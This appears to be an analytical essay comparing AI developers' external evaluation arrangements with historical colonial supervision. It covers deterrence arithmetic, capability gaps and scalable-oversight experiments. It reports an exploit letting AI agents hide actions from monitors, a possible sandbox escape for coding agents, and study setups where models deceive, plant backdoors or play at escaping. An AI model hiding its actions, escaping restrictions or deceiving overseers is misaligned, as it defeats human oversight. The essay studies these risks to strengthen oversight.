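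SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, has a weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models should have:

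- the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave well;
- financial and operational independence from the company;
- access to how a model was trained and how its safeguards work, as well as to the model;
- freedom to publish their observations without prior restriction.

METR had proposed conditions the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an engineer may speak more freely without a manager in the room. For experiments on unreleased models, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. The two lists largely agree, but SecureBio's terms do not meet Anthropic's fourth condition.

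### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November and promised the evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Access varies by evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes most of the limits.

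| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
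| Goodfire | Analyse models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Specific claims like these are easier to disprove than a general assurance that a model is safe. But Apollo can examine only the agreed models and periods, so it could miss a problem in another model.

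OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its two public reports, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

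Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and withheld the logs, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment, but not the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken or malicious statements, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report.

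Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. But he argues that they do not meet Altman's September pledge, which he understands as a promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mother Jones objects that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

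OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the criticism still applies. An evaluator whose contacts OpenAI selects does not have the access of an employee, who can walk over to a colleague's desk and ask a question.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed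 him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals were a warning to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reported by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators.

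Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. A company has good reason to punish someone who leaks its security arrangements, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss the details. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

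Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Employees are the people most likely to raise an alarm about an AI developer, because the public cannot see what happens in a training run. But they depend on the company for their jobs, as people in a League mandate depended on the ruler to forward their petitions. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect them and make real leaks easier to identify. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues, with a few named exceptions, comes close to such a rule.

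### Why a company might not fear its evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and experts told Reuters that this threatens evaluators' independence. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares companies that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A rating agency that gave poor grades risked losing customers. The article also notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one model release at a time.

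This comparison only partly fits METR, which does not accept payment for its risk assessments but accepts access to models and free use of them. METR still depends on AI companies, because it cannot do this work without access. Apollo's pilot lasts only four months, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

But concern for reputation discourages leniency. A company admits evaluators partly so that outsiders will believe its safety claims, and praise from an evaluator known to be lenient would do little to persuade them. Evaluators also have reputations to protect. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes this as evidence of Goodfire's motives, though he thinks its new assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

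In the deterrence condition, embedded evaluators mainly raise *p*, the chance of exposure. None of the agreements described here sets a fine or an automatic pause after a bad finding, so the loss *L* depends on how customers, investors and governments react. It can still be large. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Published findings may help regulators and courts punish a company, which evaluators cannot do themselves.

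The right to announce redactions also raises *L*, because a company that hides an important finding may have to explain why. The right is less useful if readers cannot judge how important the redacted passage was.

The number of evaluators limits *p*. Anthropic compared its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still preferred the scheme to having none, and wanted the team to grow as the models became more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the scheme exactly the oversight people had been asking for. A more important difference between bank examiners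 and METR is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them.

### What the evaluators have published

The clearest result so far came from a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Both researchers were accompanied on site, and the devices they used never left the building. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

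OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

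That spring, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards of its model GPT-5.5 before release, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. An agreement could prevent this by giving the evaluator the right to return and repeat the failed test before release.

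In March METR had also reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

In May METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report, and prepared an updated review to match. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

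The new right to publish had a harder test in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which it had studied with deep access for several months. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR told readers that the report was missing some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

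Publishing this estimate was useful, because outsiders who see only released models can easily underestimate how fast a company is moving. But the redactions cover one of the most important parts of the argument. A twofold speed-up may soon fade if research is about to hit a bottleneck, and may grow otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot check its reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic wrote that policy and decides how to apply it. METR has the right to say publicly that a threshold has been crossed, but it has no power to stop the research. So far, the documented effects of outside evaluation are repairs to monitoring systems and revisions to a report, which are easier for a company to accept than a delay.

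### A standards authority run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could make such evaluations more uniform. The Information reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

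The planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The three AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. As a result, no government agency would supervise the new authority, and its enforcement powers are still undecided.

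Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a stronger version in July. Companies would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Once the process was shown to work, they could not deploy a model in the United States without this testing. The authority would then have a serious penalty, because a company that refused would lose its home market.

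Certification could weaken a company's influence over its evaluator if the authority assigned auditors to companies. If companies could choose from a list, they could pick the most lenient auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations article also raises concerns about who would control the authority. FINRA's rules require members from outside the industry to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but outsiders can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The article proposes that AI companies should fund shared testing tools but not the writing of the safety standards.

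Neither change would give other countries a say. According to the article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. If the authority published its test results, these allies could still use them when deciding whether to admit a model to their markets.

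## When the supervised party is more capable than its supervisor

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see only what the companies show them, but they can usually understand it. The same was true of colonial supervisors. The League's Commission could not question the women wounded by a gendarme's gun in the French Cameroons, but its members would have understood the women's answers. If the ruler were an AI system with authority over people, a supervisor might not understand the evidence. The *capability gap* is how far the supervised party exceeds the supervisor in knowledge and skill. If the gap is wide enough, a supervisor could have every document and still be unable to tell good government from bad.

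Colonial rulers also claimed to be more capable than the people they governed. Their claim rested largely on prejudice, and in theory the governed would outgrow their supposed immaturity. An AI could really be more capable than people, and the gap could keep growing.

### Older arguments about rule by the wise

The idea that the wisest should govern is at least as old as Plato. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture on nuclear weapons, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) called it *guardianship*. Guardians would know what the public good is and how to achieve it, and would have the virtue to pursue it. Dahl chose nuclear weapons because few subjects offer a better case for leaving decisions to experts. But those experts also had to answer moral questions, such as whether it is right to risk a nuclear war to prevent one. He saw no reason to think them especially qualified to answer such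 questions, and suspected that their specialism might even weaken their moral sense.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko attributes two further arguments to Dahl. The first is that an elite will not do what it knows is right unless the people control it, and the second is that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects both because governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. For an AI ruler, the argument about control seems the strongest. A superintelligent system might know more than any human about both ethics and engineering, but that would not show that it acts on what it knows.

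The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when the ruler behaves well. In his view, people are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their lives, and he calls the opposite condition domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this view to AI, explains that people escape domination through "antipower", a reciprocal power over whoever governs them. The people of Western Samoa, for example, were better treated after New Zealand elected a Labour government in 1935, but they had no vote in that election and could not have stopped the next government from reversing the policy.

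The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent sees the state as a fiduciary, like a trustee who must manage someone else's property for that person's benefit. According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, this theory requires that the ruler act in the interest of the governed and that the arrangement be revocable, but not that the governed choose their ruler. An AI could in principle meet those terms, but people would have to be able to tell when to revoke its authority.

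### Six tests for an AI ruler

Rost argues that theories of government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He drops that assumption and imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited matter, such as checking that states obey a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. The AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the problems that follow do not depend on its being hostile.

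The arrangement must pass six tests, and failing any one is enough to reject it.

| Test | What it asks | Result for the AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can they effectively contest what it does? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails; better institutions might repair it |
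| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails; better institutions might repair it |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The AI fails on subsidiarity because its powers would tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well, it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and the boundaries of any task are vague. Rost suggests rigid constitutional limits for the first problem, crisis rules agreed in advance for the second, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes for the third. The AI fails on resilience because everything depends on one system. Having several AIs check one another might fix that.

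Legitimacy is harder to repair. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque because people lack the tools to read it from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk-scoring program in sentencing, with warnings about its limits. The program was opaque only because its developer claimed a trade secret. Better tools or disclosure rules can deal with opacity, but they cannot help people follow reasoning that is beyond human understanding. The usual remedies for domination are to reform the institution or replace its officials, and neither would help if its power comes from the capability gap itself.

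The claim about legitimacy is open to doubt. Rost thinks an AI restricted to reasons people can follow would lose its advantage. But a mathematical proof can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check, and some political decisions may be similar. People could also judge the AI by its record, as they judge a central bank by inflation. Rost replies that a much more capable ruler could influence the measures people used to judge it, and that nobody could say what would have happened without it.

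Another objection is that the tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail them. Rost answers that existing institutions get varied results, and that central banks largely pass when tested for accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it does not fully answer the objection, because people could understand every institution in that comparison.

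### Why separate checks can fail together

One check on a powerful body can be weak while the others hold. A central bank, for example, may explain its decisions poorly and still have to answer to legislators, who can decline to reappoint its governor. Rost argues that a wide capability gap removes this protection. Following an explanation, judging an answer in a hearing and knowing when to impose a sanction all require the supervisor to be able to evaluate what the ruler is doing. Without that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all weaken at once. Rost still classes accountability as a technical problem, but concedes that the label may understate how deep the difficulty goes.

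The deterrence condition shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, a report, letters of complaint and inspections together had a 0.316 chance of exposing a breach, and deterrence required more than 0.25. That calculation assumed that the supervisor would recognise a breach when it saw the evidence. Let *u* be the chance that it can, and suppose that when it cannot, all three channels are useless. Then

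p = u × 0.316

If the supervisor understands the ruler's conduct only half the time (*u* = 0.5), *p* falls to 0.158 and the ruler is no longer deterred. To restore deterrence, *u* would have to exceed 0.79. Adding channels would help only up to a point, because *p* can never exceed *u*. At a *u* of 0.2, no number of inspectors or improvement in the postal service would be enough to deter the ruler.

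In the colonial cases, the channels failed together when the ruler controlled them all. A supervisor could respond by accepting letters directly or sending its own interpreter. Neither remedy would raise *u*. The loss *L* is also uncertain, since a very capable AI might evade a shutdown and might not care about losing its position the way a government does.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

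Researchers have tried to measure how the gap affects oversight by having weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set overseers, called "Guards", against the models they oversaw, called "Houdinis", in four games. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Guard's general ability were rated 400 points below the Houdini's.

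| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find behaviour hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. This can help when the overseer has the easier task, but every stage has to succeed.

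The results depended on each side's own capability as well as the size of the gap between them. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped Houdinis more than Guards, though mainly because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked, not ones that were harder to spot.

These percentages don't measure how likely a human supervisory body would be to lose control of an AI ruler. The researchers told the models to deceive, the escape was role-play, and the backdoors were simpler than real attacks. The ability ratings came from an online ranking that Engels and colleagues call imperfect, and the models tested, which date from early 2025, are now far behind the leading ones. Still, the results suggest that a weaker overseer can fail often even when it knows exactly what to look for, and a real supervisor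 may not know that.

A standing supervisor would also have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if each failure were permanent, the chance of keeping control would shrink with every round. With an invented failure rate of 1 per cent per review, that chance would drop below one half after 69 reviews, and at 10 per cent it would do so after seven. Supervision of South West Africa failed for decades and the territory still became independent, but an AI that had escaped control might not leave its supervisor a second chance.

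Human overseers have done somewhat better in newer work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies, each with two possible answers. About half began with a mistaken view of the subject. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a weighted vote among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which is still far from reliable.

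People's accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, whether right or wrong. The League's Commission was in much the same position when it heard only the ruler's representative. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment of this type, human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

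Results for AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the variation, though it tested only five pairings of critic and judge, too few to establish a rule. The critic commented on a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. In three pairings this clearly helped the weaker judge, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them.

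The weakest judges may need a procedure other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together. With one pair of advisers, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge but did worse for stronger ones. A supervisor would therefore need to know how far behind the supervised party it was before choosing a method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a deliberately weakened judge gained more from extra rounds of debate but was still much less robust than a normal one. The paper also describes a debater that routinely invented quotations from its opponent.

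### Giving the supervisor its own AI

The main reply to Rost is that a supervisor can have help supervising a capable AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people without it. In the deterrence example, good tools would raise *u*.

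Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, apply the idea to an international body. Human commissions would judge whether AI systems had violated rights such as the right to life. AI tools would help them forecast the consequences of a system's behaviour and uncover attempts to deceive them. Later commissions, with better tools, could revise earlier judgments, so an AI that deceived its supervisor would risk being exposed later. This would deter the AI only if it cared about distant penalties and had not influenced the later commission. Bajgar and Horenovsky call such influence a serious open problem, and they accept that handing control of AI to other AI carries risks.

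The supervisor must then trust its tools. A tool much weaker than the ruler may miss what the ruler is doing, but a tool as capable as the ruler would be just as hard for the supervisor to check. The company that built the ruler might also have made the tool, in which case the supervisor would again be relying on accounts written by the party under examination.

Using several tools seems an obvious safeguard, but it works only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges which of two responses was better and measured how far their errors coincided. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much independent evidence as

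n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

separate judges. With a correlation of 0.206, ten judges were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which is when people are likely to rely on them more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge that are built differently. Such shared errors also weaken the case for having several AI rulers check one another, one of the repairs Rost considers possible.

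The majority vote of the three leading models was still right 93.3 per cent of the time on one test, slightly better than a mixed panel with far more independent evidence. But nobody was trying to fool the models. An AI ruler that wanted to hide something would have reason to look for cases that all the supervisor's tools get wrong. The exploit that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring system was a weakness of this sort.

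A supervisor needs less trust in a tool that points to something people can check themselves. The critics studied by Elasky and colleagues could name an input that made a program fail. A critic of government could similarly point to a missing payment or a broken rule. It is much less clear what it could point to when the question is whether a ruler divided land fairly. Elasky and colleagues have not tested their method on questions without a checkable answer.

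## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A wide capability gap would be a new problem, but outside supervisors have faced most of their other difficulties before. The table compares the main cases on the six questions listed earlier. The Congo Free State has no row because nobody had the job of supervising it.

| Ruler | Why it accepted supervision | What it had to report | What the supervisor could find out for itself | How people could complain | What followed a bad finding | How it ended |
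|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League mandate powers | Annexation had become hard to defend | Yearly answers to a questionnaire | Press, debates and studies, but no visits | In writing, through the ruler | Publicity and a polite request | Independence or trusteeship, except in South West Africa |
| UN trusteeship powers | They kept the territories and drafted most of the terms | Yearly report | A short visit every third year | Directly, in writing or in person | A resolution | Independence, alone or as part of a neighbour |
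| United States in the Marshall Islands | It kept the islands and a veto | Yearly report | Visits, but not to the test sites | Directly | A resolution, then safety precautions | Self-government in association with the United States |
| Australia on Nauru | It kept phosphate at cost price | Yearly report without full phosphate accounts | Visits | Directly | Resolutions, and a settlement 25 years after independence | Independence |
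| South Africa in South West Africa after 1946 | It refused | Nothing from 1949 | Published laws and exiles' accounts | Directly, though it stopped some from travelling | Court opinions and loss of the mandate | Independence after a war |
| UN mission in Kosovo | Pressure from the Council of Europe | Quarterly report to the Security Council | Files the mission agreed to hand over | To an advisory panel, until March 2010 | A letter of regret | The panel closed in 2016 |
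| Occupying powers in Iraq | They needed UN consent to sell oil | Audited accounts | Payments and contracts, with gaps | No procedure | Publicity and special audits | The occupation authority dissolved in 2004 |
| Board of Peace in Gaza | It wanted UN authority | A report every six months, on subjects it chooses | Nothing of its own | No procedure | Criticism in the Security Council | Authority lapses after 2027 unless renewed |
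| Anthropic and OpenAI | They wanted outsiders to believe their safety claims | Whatever each agreement requires | Internal systems and staff, within limits | No procedure for the public | Publication, with redactions | The company can stop |

No supervisor in the table could fine a ruler or dismiss its officials. The UN General Assembly came closest when it revoked South Africa's mandate, but South Africa kept governing the territory for another 23 years. Supervisors' findings therefore had consequences only when voters, lenders, allies or courts acted on them.

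Supervisors got stricter terms when the ruler needed something it did not yet have, as Italy did in Somaliland and the occupying powers did in Iraq. The Board of Peace is an exception, because it wanted the Security Council's authority and got it in return for a report that it writes itself. A ruler's need gives governments a chance to demand stricter terms, but they might not take it.

### Why rulers complied

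Belgium sent food aid to Rwanda after the League's Commission paid attention to the situation there, which is good evidence that rulers care about their reputation abroad. But concern for its reputation did not stop France from bombarding Damascus again about two months after the Commission questioned the French representative in Rome.

New Zealand changed its policy in Western Samoa because of opposition at home, and only after its voters elected a Labour government. The League had dismissed the Samoans' petition and had little to do with the change. In the Iraq case, domestic critics were much better informed. Members of the US Congress had the auditors' figures and an inspector general of their own, but the US Army still paid nearly all the costs that Pentagon auditors had questioned on a contractor's oil work.

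Rival states have a motive to read a ruler's reports closely. When Germany pressed Britain over closer union in East Africa, Britain publicly promised to provide information but did not change its policy. In French Cameroon, the banned party's petitions were not properly examined, even though the Soviet Union sat on the Trusteeship Council. The ruling powers held half the votes and could dismiss Soviet criticism as propaganda.

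The material burden of staying best explains why South Africa left Namibia. But material burden cannot explain why Britain and Belgium moved the border between Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi the year after the Commission objected to it, because leaving the border alone would have placed almost no burden on them.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because each describes a source of *L*, the loss a ruler expects from exposure. How large that loss must be to make the ruler change course depends on *g*, the gain from carrying on. Britain and Belgium lost nothing valuable by moving a border, so some embarrassment was enough. A ruler gave up far more by leaving a territory it wanted to keep, and only material loss, or the prospect of it, explains those departures well.

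### What each power achieved

| Power | Facts the ruler had not volunteered | Change in the ruler's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Few, though a fixed questionnaire made gaps easier to see | More health spending in Tanganyika |
| Questioning | Some details from officials who ran the territories | A British promise to report on East African union |
| Complaints | The lack of warning about contaminated water on Rongelap | Better precautions at later tests, but no end to testing |
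| Visits | What the ruler's opponents wanted | Little; Britain rejected the mission's timetable |
| Audits | Missing oil meters, barter deals and questionable costs in Iraq | Little before the occupation authority dissolved |
| Resident staff | A way for AI agents to hide from OpenAI's monitors | Repairs, according to OpenAI |
| Revocation | None | None for two decades, though it made annexation harder |

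Complaints, audits and resident staff uncovered the most, because they reached people or records that the ruler had not selected. Visiting missions uncovered less, because they were short and local officials helped them throughout. Resident staff had a mixed record, however, since Italy could ignore the UN's advisers in Somaliland.

Supervisors that learned more about a ruler's conduct did not always have more influence over it. The auditors in Iraq uncovered a great deal but recovered very little. Although the Assembly learned less about French Togoland, it got supervised elections there by withholding its consent to end the trusteeship. Most supervisors could only criticise a ruler after it had acted.

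### Evidence from other kinds of monitoring

These cases are not a random sample. Historians write about the ones that produced a scandal or a large archive, while a ruler that quietly dropped a bad plan for fear of exposure left little trace. Several causes also tended to act at once. South Africa faced a war, an arms embargo and a shortage of credit in the same years, so any estimate of how much each one mattered is a guess. Research on human rights treaties and elections covers more governments, and some of it has a comparison group.

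Human rights treaties rely on much the same powers as the League and the UN used in the territories they supervised. The United Nations' *Crimes against humanity* (2016), a survey of treaty texts, lists powers that include reports, individual complaints, inquiries and visits. Independent experts sit on most of the committees that use these powers, and the governments under review usually nominate and elect those experts.

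Self-reporting looks better in this research than it does in the colonial cases. Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, examined governments' reports under the Convention against Torture and linked reporting with less torture. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, suggest how this could happen:

- Officials absorb the treaty's standards through repeated contact with the committee.
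- Governments learn how to meet those standards.
- Local groups use the process to campaign.
- Domestic law develops in response.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment because a government that has already begun to reform may report more diligently. The mechanisms also depend on conditions that many governed peoples lacked. A campaign group in a modern democracy can use a report against its own government at the next election. The Duala in French Cameroon had no such election, and their petitions reached the League through France.

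Election observation allows a sharper test, because observers visit only some polling stations. For Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) gave each team a list of stations. OSCE staff chose the stations only to cover the country and avoid overlaps, so the assignment was close to random. Most of the fraud that year favoured the incumbent, Robert Kocharian.

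| Comparison | Difference in Kocharian's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| First round, stations with observers against those without | 5.9 points lower |
| Second round, stations with observers against those without | 2.0 points lower |
| Second round, effect of a first-round visit | 4.0 points lower |

Kocharian won 49.48 per cent in the first round, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a second, so observers may have forced the runoff. The lasting effect of a first-round visit suggests that officials expected observers to come back.

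Coverage was uneven, however, with observers reaching about 70 per cent of stations in the capital but only 26 per cent in one northern region. The first-round difference fell only to 5.5 points after adjusting for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, where Kocharian came from. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* cautions that the difference might not reflect fraud, since the observers' presence could have affected the vote indirectly. And if officials moved their cheating to stations without observers, the comparison overstates the overall fall in fraud.

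A natural experiment in Ukraine supports this. *The Effect of Election Observation* reports that observers had immediate and lasting effects on local political actors during the 2004 presidential election. In Indonesia that year, the Carter Center, an American election-monitoring group, tried assigning its observers at random. The incumbent president, Megawati Sukarnoputri, did better where observers went, possibly because they made officials follow the rules more closely. Few people had expected fraud, and she lost the election anyway. Observers can therefore change officials' behaviour without hurting the government that invited them.

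The results support the idea that an independent witness on the spot can deter abuse, but they give less support to the way the Trusteeship Council used its missions. OSCE observers did not announce which stations they would visit, while a UN mission agreed the timing of its visit with the ruler. An election is also easier to watch than a colony, because much of the cheating happens in known places on one day. Even so, the observers in Armenia saw significant irregularities in more than 10 per cent of the stations they visited.

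### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers control most of what outsiders know about them, as colonial rulers did, and their own reports can mislead in similar ways. In May 2026 METR concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence. For a later assessment, METR spent about eleven weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

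METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Only someone with access to the company's internal data could have made that criticism with much confidence.

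Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, whereas colonial powers only helped choose the League's Commission. Neither arrangement gave the governed people or the public a say.

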